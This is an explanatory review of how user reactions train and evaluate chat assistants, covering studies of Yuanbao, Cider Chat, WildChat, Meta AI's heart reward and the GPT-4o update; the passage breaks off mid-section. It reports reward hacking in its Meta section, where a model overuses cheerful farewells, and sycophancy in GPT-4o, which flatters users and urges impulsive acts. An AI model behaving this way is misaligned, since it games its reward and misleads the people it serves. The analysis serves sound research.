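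There were 159 repeated requests for every dislike, but many of the repeats may not be complaints. People use Yuanbao for chit-chat and role-play as well as for information, and someone who enjoyed a riddle may send the same request again to get a new one. To learn how well a repeat indicates a bad reply, Tencent would have to compare how often people repeat themselves after good and bad replies. Suppose that 10% of replies are bad, and that people repeat their request after 30% of bad replies and 15% of good ones. A reply followed by a repeat would then have only an 18% chance of being bad, compared with 10% for replies overall.

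The rules also miss users who give up without pressing dislike, because every other rule depends on the user's next message. In a separate sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant responded badly to the complaint.

### Thumbs and typed frustration at Google

Programmers at Google also express dissatisfaction much more often in words than with a button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, an internal Google coding assistant. They randomly chose 372 users who had each made more than ten requests. Only about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns in these users' conversations, or 0.6%, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

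The researchers then had a language model rate the sentiment of each message that followed a reply. It often misclassified pasted error messages as frustration, so they used a model to extract the programmer's own words and rated only those. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% were positive, together 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. Two of the researchers labelled samples of the messages in context, and their labels matched the model's in 75% of cases overall and 85% of the negative ones.

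Thumbs presses are only a weak check on these ratings, because just 32 turns had both a press and a message that wasn't neutral. In those turns, the press and the rating agreed more often than chance would explain. Programmers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to use Cider Chat in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15.

Unlike a thumbs-down, a typed complaint can lead to a better answer right away. For example, a programmer who points out a missing case may get corrected code. But a frustrated message doesn't prove that the reply was bad. Nam and colleagues note that people can be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers unclear requests as another cause.

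### Press rates and the balance of up and down

Several smaller studies report press rates for more specialised assistants. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers Asta, which writes reports for researchers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where AI comments on draft papers, and *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) examines AI comments on the grammar of students' English essays. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the researchers asked participants to submit feedback after each completed analysis.

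| Assistant | Feedback counted | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Dislikes | 0.16% of sessions |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Asta | Thumbs up or down | Under 2% of reports |
| Paper reviewer | Likes and dislikes | 2.5% of comments |
| Essay feedback | Likes and dislikes | About 3% of comments viewed |
| Genomics assistant | Requested feedback | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

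The rates have different denominators, so small differences between them mean little. The genomics assistant stands out because its users had agreed to a study and knew the researchers wanted their opinion. People evidently have opinions about replies but don't volunteer them.

Surveys can give a misleading impression of how often people press feedback buttons. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 53% of the roughly 400 people who had used ChatGPT's thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. They may have overestimated, and the survey over-represented people who give feedback.

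Users who press a rating button tend to press like. Likes made up 59% of the votes on the paper reviewer and 92% on the essay comments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Claude's ratings in late 2024 were thumbs-up. By contrast, negative messages to Cider Chat outnumbered positive ones by seven to one. Counting only thumbs could therefore make users seem much happier than reading their messages would.

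OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use relied mainly on a classifier that looked for satisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025 it found more than four satisfied messages for every dissatisfied one, the opposite of the balance in Cider Chat. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes the study's finding that requests for information or advice got better ratings than other messages, both from the classifier and in users' direct feedback. Those replies may have been better, or users may have missed more of their errors, since someone who asks for a fact may not know that the answer is wrong, while a user can often see at once that code doesn't run. The finding also compares kinds of request, so it doesn't show what kinds of people press the feedback buttons.

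### Predicting which replies users dislike

For the main prediction test, Hong and colleagues used 1,000 replies that Yuanbao's users had disliked and 1,000 they had liked. Each of 26 language models read the conversation up to and including the reply, then predicted whether the user was satisfied. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows some of the results, including those of a model that Tencent trained for the task.

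| Model | Correct overall | Correct on liked replies | Correct on disliked replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 64.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| Tencent's trained model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 untrained models predicted likes better than dislikes, and 20 of them missed more than half of the dislikes. A company that used one of these 20 as a model judge (a language model that grades or compares replies) would miss most of the replies its users disliked. The models did worse when given a "neutral" option, because many of them chose it for the difficult dislikes.

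Asking the models to reason step by step or showing them examples gave inconsistent results. Having them first infer what the user knew, wanted and felt helped more, raising accuracy by an average of 4.54 percentage points across five models.

Tencent used 8,559 disliked and 8,547 liked replies to train its own judge, based on its Hunyuan 3 model. The judge got only 38 more of the 2,000 test cases right than Claude Opus 4.7, but 258 more than Hunyuan 3 Preview. Users' likes and dislikes therefore contain patterns that a model can learn. Some of the improvement may come from predicting dissatisfaction more often, since the trained model caught more dislikes but also misjudged more of the liked replies.

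Half the replies in the test were disliked, so the results don't show how well the model would find dislikes in ordinary use. If it judged one reply from each of the 40,000 sessions, including the 65 disliked ones, it would catch about 47 of those. If it also flagged 17.9% of the others, the same share as for liked replies in the test, it would flag about 7,150 more replies. Many of the users who received them may have been dissatisfied without pressing anything, but data on button presses can't show how many.

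### Long answers and other complaints

Yuanbao's users didn't explain their dislikes, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest a reason for each, then grouped the reasons and had people check them. The most common reason was verbosity (34.3%), followed by incomplete tasks (24.8%), misunderstood requests (11.5%) and factual errors (11.0%). These reasons are educated guesses. When the same model predicted users' reactions to these replies, it judged 38.5% of them satisfactory, so some of its reasons are for dislikes it did not predict.

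The message lengths give some support to the verbosity label. Disliked replies averaged 836 characters, only 12% more than the 748 for liked ones, but the questions they answered were much shorter, averaging 26 characters instead of 39. Users may have wanted short answers to short questions, though short questions are also easier to misunderstand. Making every reply shorter could displease other users, since knowledge and detail were among the most common reasons the model gave for likes.

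Users can object only to errors they notice, so Yuanbao may still make factual errors often even though they account for a low share of dislikes. These dislikes also can't show whether users would reject harmful replies, because the researchers removed sexual, violent and other harmful content before building the test, and safety problems or refusals accounted for only 0.9% of the remaining dislikes.

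Hong and colleagues also used the trained judge to grade new replies to 4,900 requests for which users had disliked the original answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its replies passing. In cases where one reply passed and another failed, the researchers found that the opening sentence often mattered. A plain "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" did better than formally thanking the user for the correction, although it contained no more information. An assistant trained with this judge as its reward signal could therefore earn more reward by changing its manner without improving its answers.

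### The dislikes that models miss

The trained judge was wrong about 456 of the 2,000 replies. Some of these errors may be due to noise. If one press in ten were a slip that recorded the opposite of what the user thought, even a judge that knew every user's opinion would score only 90%. The test probably contains fewer slips than ordinary logs, because a language model had screened out cases it scored low for credibility. Predicting unscreened presses would probably be harder.

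Other dislikes may depend on facts that never appeared in the conversation. Suppose an assistant lists the documents needed to open a bank account, and the user presses dislike after her local branch turns her away. The reply may look excellent to anyone who reads it. Models do better when they first infer the user's needs, which suggests that they can work out some of this context from the conversation, but Tencent could learn the rest only by asking the user.

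A model may also fail to recognise a problem that the text reveals. Hong and colleagues tested three people with experience in customer-service call centres on 50 replies each. The three identified between 72% and 76% of the disliked replies, about twice the share that the median untrained model caught. The samples were small, but a gap that large suggests most of the untrained models overlooked problems that people could see. The trained judge caught about the same share as the three people did.

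The experts' overall accuracy was only 66% to 74%, because they also wrongly expected users to dislike about a third of the liked replies. The trained judge did better overall, so the experts' errors don't set a limit on what a model could predict, but they show how hard it is to judge someone else's satisfaction from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that human annotators in the ChatGPT study barely agreed about users' satisfaction. Their agreement on 149 conversations was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

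What a company should do about the errors depends on their cause. If they are mostly noise, it can safely ignore them, and if they come from private context, it can ask users why they pressed dislike. But if they come from a blind spot, replacing users' dislikes with a model judge would discard the complaints that the model can't recognise. Untrained judges also differ greatly from one another, and can differ greatly from a trained one. GPT-5.2 approved 78.3% of its own replies to the 4,900 requests, while Tencent's trained judge approved 30.8% of them.

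Presses that are hard to predict individually can still be informative in aggregate. *Working with AI* (2025) examined 100,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in which users had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down at least once. Across kinds of work, the share of positive feedback had a correlation above 0.75 with the share of conversations in which a language model judged the task complete. Averaging largely cancels out accidental presses and private circumstances, but not selection effects. If people who ask for help with data analysis press mainly when they are annoyed, Copilot will seem bad at it no matter how many conversations are included. The researchers therefore used a separate random sample of about 100,000 conversations for most of their analysis.

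## WildChat and LMSYS: complaints with and without an explanation

Typed complaints often give the reason that a thumbs-down leaves out, so researchers can use them to estimate how much a company fails to learn when a user says only "bad". Two public collections of chat logs contain many such complaints. WildChat comes from a free service that let people use OpenAI's GPT models in return for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from the site behind Chatbot Arena, where people compare models, so many of its users were testing a model rather than relying on it.

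Researchers disagree about how useful these complaints are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models on the content of users' complaints and got mixed results. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reply that complaints are very useful and that model judges don't detect the improvement from training on them.

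### Finding complaints in the logs

Both groups sort complaints with a scheme from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs and trained models on them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of complaint | Example | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "The treaty dates from 1848, not 1884" | What is wrong and how to fix it |
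| Error without a correction | "That's wrong" | Only that something is wrong |
| Rephrased request | "I meant a summary for children" | What the user wanted |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure about the date?" | Where the user has doubts |

"That's wrong" is the closest written equivalent of a thumbs-down.

Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. In the later turns, more than half the messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. But the LMSYS conversations came from the earlier study's labelled examples, which all contained feedback, so complaints are probably less common on LMSYS as a whole than in this sample.

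In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. It counted a message as negative only if the user clearly expressed dissatisfaction, whereas the scheme in the table also counts messages that ask for something the reply left out. Even so, 17% is far higher than the rate at which Yuanbao's users pressed dislike, which was one session in 615.

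Finding complaints automatically is difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi used GPT-4o-mini to find them for their larger experiments. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Their training data therefore probably included many messages that weren't complaints.

### Training on what users said

The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from each collection of logs in which GPT-4o-mini had detected a complaint. They then had the same model write two new versions of the reply the user had complained about, one from the original request alone and one from the request, the first reply and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of new replies.

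GPT-4 graded the trained models on two tests that use different scoring scales. MT-Bench has short questions, averaging about 90 tokens (words or parts of words), while WildBench has more complex requests, averaging about 500.

| Trained model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
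| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on short questions in three of four comparisons and worsened results on long requests in all four. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what people want but haven't said. If users often ask for a plot and then complain that an axis has no label, the model learns to add labels unasked. That helps with vague requests. But WildBench's requests are mostly detailed and clear, and a model that has learned to guess may follow them less closely.

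The researchers also trained models using only whether the feedback was positive or negative, which is roughly what a company learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their training method, KTO, makes a model more likely to produce replies like those that users praised and less likely to produce ones like those they criticised. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral started much lower and improved clearly with WildChat feedback, but only slightly with LMSYS feedback. It improved far more when trained on the rewritten replies, but those came from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing why users complained.

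### How much an explanation adds

Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed replies with known errors to measure that value directly. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and assumed that OpenAI's o3 model had answered them correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping a cause and its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses the word "inactive" and deletes every account. People who checked a sample of 64 faulty answers agreed that 92% were wrong.

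Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three short complaints about each error. One included the correction, one identified the problem without correcting it, and one stated only that the reply was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with or without a complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error.

| What the model learned from the user | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
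|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The reply is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Revisions made with a full correction fixed 9 to 32 percentage points more of the errors than revisions made without feedback. The gain was 6 to 17 points when the feedback identified the problem, and 3 to 10 points when it indicated only that there was one. A bare complaint therefore provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction.

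Even that third is uncertain for the stronger model. The researchers tested the shorter complaints on 400 replies, so the model's gain of 3.4 points amounts to about 14 replies and could be partly due to chance. In a breakdown by type of error, a bare complaint lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate at fixing a swapped cause and effect from 84.8% to 79.6%, perhaps because a model told only that something is wrong sometimes changes a part that was right.

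A real thumbs-down would probably help even less, because the bare complaints in the experiment were always true. Suppose users press thumbs-down on 1,000 replies, of which 400 contain an error and 600 are correct but too long or unwelcome. With a gain of 3.4 points, telling Gemini 3 Flash that all 1,000 are wrong would correct about 14 more errors than asking it for improvements. But if the false complaints led the model to introduce errors into 5% of the correct replies, that would add 30 errors. An explanation would let the model check whether the complaint is right before changing anything.

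### Complaints that apply to one person

Even a clear and justified complaint may not apply to anyone else. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may then explain that it should be vegan. This helps in the rest of the conversation, but a model trained on that correction might give vegan recipes to everyone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each complaint in their real conversations would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them and couldn't assess another 7%.

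Liu, Zhang and Choi did not separate general complaints from personal ones. If their data had a similar mix, about half of the complaints taught the models what one person wanted. This may be another reason training on complaints lowered the WildBench scores.

One message can also contain both kinds of complaint. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and compare each part with the original request. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word explanation of photosynthesis and gets 300 words. The user then complains about the length, says that a comparison with cooking would have helped, and asks for a poem about the sea. The researchers' method would treat these three parts differently:

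- The length is a general fault, because every correct reply to that request has to respect the limit.
- The cooking comparison is a refinement, because a reply can be correct without it.
- The poem is a new request, so it provides no lesson about the first reply.

The model learns to avoid general faults in all its replies. A separate component learns when a refinement suits a request and whether the reply still needs it. The method performed well on two tests of learning from feedback, but it requires the user's words.

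### Why a model judge may miss the improvement

Earlier studies found smaller gains than these results would suggest, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute to the way those studies compared replies. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro again act as judge, this time comparing pairs of revisions, one written with a full correction and one without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the judge preferred the one with feedback in 27% of cases and the one without in 38%, and rated the rest as ties. Yet the revisions with feedback had fixed more errors.

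Some of these choices may be reasonable, because both revisions often fixed the error and the one made without feedback could be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at decisive cases, in which the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not. The table shows how often the judge chose the corrected reply.

| Source of the complaint | Revisions by Gemini 3 Flash | Revisions by Qwen3-8B |
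|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% of 205 cases | 80.8% of 574 cases |
| Real conversations | 34.0% of 215 cases | 54.0% of 274 cases |

The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to the faulty copy at least 96% of the time. But revisions differ in many ways, and those written without feedback contained more changes to style, which the judge apparently rewarded. The researchers also took revisions that still contained the error and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them again, with and without the correction. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34% of the time.

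A judge may also miss errors that it couldn't have found by itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected reply in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but in 72% of cases where it had needed the user's correction. Stronger models find more errors without help, so the average complaint will probably add less as models improve. But the complaints that still help concern errors that a model judge is especially likely to miss.

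The results from real conversations are less certain. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of complaints instead of 70%, and Qwen3-8B resolved 53% instead of 26%. But the grader was checking whether a revision addressed the complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had seen the complaint. Human agreement with the grader was also low for real conversations, at 0.24 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Some of the replies counted as wrongly rejected by the judge may therefore not have fixed the problem. Nobody checked the judge's choices by hand, because the annotators found such long and varied replies too hard to compare.

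Liu, Zhang and Choi's own results partly support the criticism. They used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two new versions of each reply. On LMSYS, the version informed by the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model wasn't given the complaint and 48% when it was. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%. Leaving out the complaint therefore makes the feedback look much less useful than it is. But even when the reward model was given the complaint, the version informed by it did no better than the other.

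The experiment with planted errors shows convincingly that an accurate explanation helps a model fix the reply it describes, and that a model judge can miss the fix. It doesn't show that training on explanations improves later replies to other people, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. Bias in the judge can't easily explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi's models did better on short questions, since GPT-4 graded both that test and WildBench. But GPT-4 may have missed more of the improvements on WildBench because the requests there are harder. Researchers could test this by training a model on explained complaints and then evaluating it on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that either runs or fails.

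### A reward model built from complaints

Written feedback can also improve a model after researchers have reduced it to a score. Peng and colleagues sorted users' reactions in WildChat into levels, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction, and dropped the unclear ones. This left about 186,000 replies with a level each. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user's reaction to a reply would be above each of the lower three levels, and added up the results:

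score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3)

If the probabilities for a reply are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, its score is 2.7. Training a small Llama model with this score raised its average result on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with a conventional reward model, itself trained on choices between replies, raised the average to 60.4.

This reward model was trained without users' explanations of what was wrong, so training does not always require them. But the researchers needed users' words to assign the levels, since a follow-up message may be a complaint, a compliment or a new question. They also used the conversations to identify complaints that the model should not learn from.

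### Complaints about proper refusals

Some users complained because the assistant had rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for such cases among the negative reactions and corrected about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the data. They also trained the smaller of their two reward models without this correction. On a standard test, that model scored a refusal above an answer for 28.5% of harmful requests, compared with 90.4% when trained with the correction.

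The uncorrected version scored higher at identifying harmless requests that should be answered, at 97.0% compared with 72.0%. It had apparently learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. The small number of complaints may have had such a large effect because refusals tend to be worded similarly, which makes them easy for a reward model to detect and penalise.

Liu, Zhang and Choi found few refusals in the same kind of data. They sampled replies that drew negative feedback, replies that drew positive feedback, and random replies. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the LMSYS replies and less than 1% of the WildChat replies, and the rates were similar whatever the feedback. They concluded that users mostly complain about poor answers rather than refusals. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' result, since a rare kind of complaint can still badly damage a reward model.

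Refusals may be more common than those figures suggest. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used a language model to detect refusals in the logs and found rates on LMSYS from 6% for one version of Vicuna to 22% for a version of Llama 2. Liu, Zhang and Choi had looked for groups of similar replies, a method that could miss refusals with unusual wording. Kireyev also counted cases in which a model said it was unable to do something.

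The logs also lack feedback from some users who disliked a refusal, because they left. Kireyev measured this by comparing what people did after the same model refused or answered nearly identical requests. The analysis covered requests that a moderation system had rated as at least slightly risky. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, refusals had no clear effect. Liu, Zhang and Choi's samples contain only replies that the user followed with another message, so they exclude everyone who left after a refusal.

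Among people who wrote again after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a character without rules. Complaints were eight times as common after refusals as after other replies. The scheme Liu, Zhang and Choi used counts a rephrased request as negative feedback, so refusals should have been more common among the replies with negative feedback than among the others. Their detector may have missed many of these reactions.

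People's votes and ratings also suggest that they dislike refusals. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which models that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against the usual 36%. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate replies to 18 ordinary factual questions. Some replies were correct, some were false, and for most participants a few were refusals. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones and were less satisfied with them, but they were least satisfied with refusals.

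Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, a short explanation, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. Among people who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. If users press thumbs-down when they are dissatisfied, an assistant that admits it can't answer will get more thumbs-downs than one that makes up an answer.

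### Praise for answering improper requests

Positive feedback can have the same bias as complaints about refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi measured the toxicity of users' messages with an automatic tool and found that, in both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than a random sample. They read some of these conversations and saw that users tended to praise the model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. On LMSYS, many users were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it to encourage it to go further.

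Praise is so rare in these logs that a few such users could account for a noticeable share of it. Liu, Zhang and Choi therefore concentrated on negative feedback. Peng and colleagues kept the praise but checked for proper refusals only among negative reactions, so their data may still reward some replies that should have been refusals.

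## Meta AI and ChatGPT: adding user reactions to the training reward

In 2025, Meta and OpenAI reported adding users' reactions to the training reward for their widely used assistants. Meta trained versions of Meta AI partly to earn heart reactions, and OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Both companies kept other rewards for qualities such as helpfulness and safety rather than training on reactions alone, which has led models to manipulate people in experiments with simulated users. The effect of the reactions therefore depended heavily on their weight in the total reward.

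### Why Meta chose hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, considered three reactions users could give to a Meta AI reply: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a heart. They wanted one that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14.

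The table shows how the odds of staying changed when a reaction's share of first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher. The last column applies each odds ratio to a hypothetical group of users, half of whom would otherwise stay.

| Reaction | Odds ratio per 10 points | Share who stay, if 50% otherwise would |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 51.2% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 48.2% |

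A thumbs-down predicted leaving about as strongly as a heart predicted staying, since 0.93 is roughly 1 divided by 1.08. Meta therefore had little reason to prefer hearts to thumbs-downs based on retention. The researchers also read some of the replies and found that hearts tended to go to encouraging, positive ones. They counted this in favour of hearts, which built a preference for that tone into the reward from the start.

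The odds ratios don't show that bad replies drove people away, because someone who dislikes chatbots may be quicker both to press thumbs-down and to leave. Han and colleagues controlled for factors including how many prompts people sent on their first day, but these don't capture attitudes toward chatbots.

Users had to press and hold a reply and then select the heart. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

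### Counting silence as rejection

Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, because one heart per thousand replies would have given the model little to learn from. They labelled the other 900,000 replies zero, as negative examples, whether a reply had annoyed the user or solved the user's problem.

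If users liked 70% of ordinary replies, about 630,000 of the 900,000 negative examples would be replies that users liked. A model trained this way predicts the chance that a user likes the reply multiplied by the chance that a user who likes such a reply gives it a heart. Suppose that 95% of people like a correct answer about tax but only 0.02% of those people give it a heart, while 70% like a warm goodbye and 0.4% of those people give it a heart. The predicted chance of a heart is 0.019% for the tax answer and 0.28% for the goodbye, so the goodbye's score is about 15 times as high even though fewer people like it.

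This distortion matters less between topics than between replies to the same prompt. During training, Meta's assistant wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Training therefore never compared a tax answer with a goodbye to another user, but it could compare that answer with the same answer followed by a cheerful farewell.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Some of that success may come from recognising the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. A second test is harder to explain that way, because ten versions of the assistant all answered the same 10,000 prompts. Their average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on real users. The model was poor at telling factual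 replies from non-factual ones, however, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was useful mainly for tone and style.

They also tested whether it matters that a user reacts to a single reply, while a rater chooses between two. They took a public dataset of raters' choices, kept one reply from each pair, labelled it accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on these single replies. Its accuracy at picking the better of two replies was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on full pairs, so the missing comparison is a small problem with enough data. However, a rater had judged every reply in that experiment, whereas the 99.9% of Meta AI's replies without a heart had no judgement.

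### More hearts and less help

Meta then trained three versions of an assistant based on its Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both trained on experts' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
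|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and may be too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many. The 28% gain was about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. The training also changed the tone of the other replies, which drew no reaction that would show whether users welcomed the change.

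Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are misleading because the score's zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the standard formula for reward models of this type, a gap of 0.25 means an expert would prefer the more helpful reply about 56% of the time. The loss with the smaller weight was slight, since a gap of 0.07 lowers that figure to about 52%.

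Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points with the smaller weight, and tripling the weight did not increase them further. The rise may be partly because the heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals, much as the uncorrected reward model trained on WildChat did. The researchers tried removing such examples with a simple safety classifier, which hardly helped, and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias. The results suggest that it offset only part of the bias.

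Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the larger weight also overused sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When one user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

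This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score should measure. The farewells probably contributed little to the score. If replies with "bye" still drew hearts at twice the average rate, the extra farewells would have raised hearts by only about 2%, out of a total rise of 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as an improvement or as reward hacking. Replies in which encouragement replaced useful criticism are also harder to spot than an absurd goodbye, so nobody can count them.

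Meta had picked hearts partly because they predicted retention, but Han and colleagues did not train for retention itself and left that to future work. They suspected that the farewells might please people briefly but reduce long-term use.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

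The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally does. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed.

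For GPT-4's reward models, OpenAI had used feedback about factual errors, which other people could check. A general reward for thumbs-up, by contrast, counts a user's approval whatever the reason for it.

The update, known internally as HH, passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with extravagant language. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releases, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company released HH despite the team's unease.

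The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the disagreement. OpenAI's tests measure, among other things, how often users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the replies were better. Meta's count of hearts was circular in the same way, but its separate helpfulness score showed that the replies had become less helpful as the hearts increased.

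OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It then promised to block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and in some cases let volunteers try models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs ratings.

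### How a mixed reward tips towards flattery

Some invented scores show how a new signal can overturn a behaviour that the main reward still discourages. Suppose training adds two rewards together:

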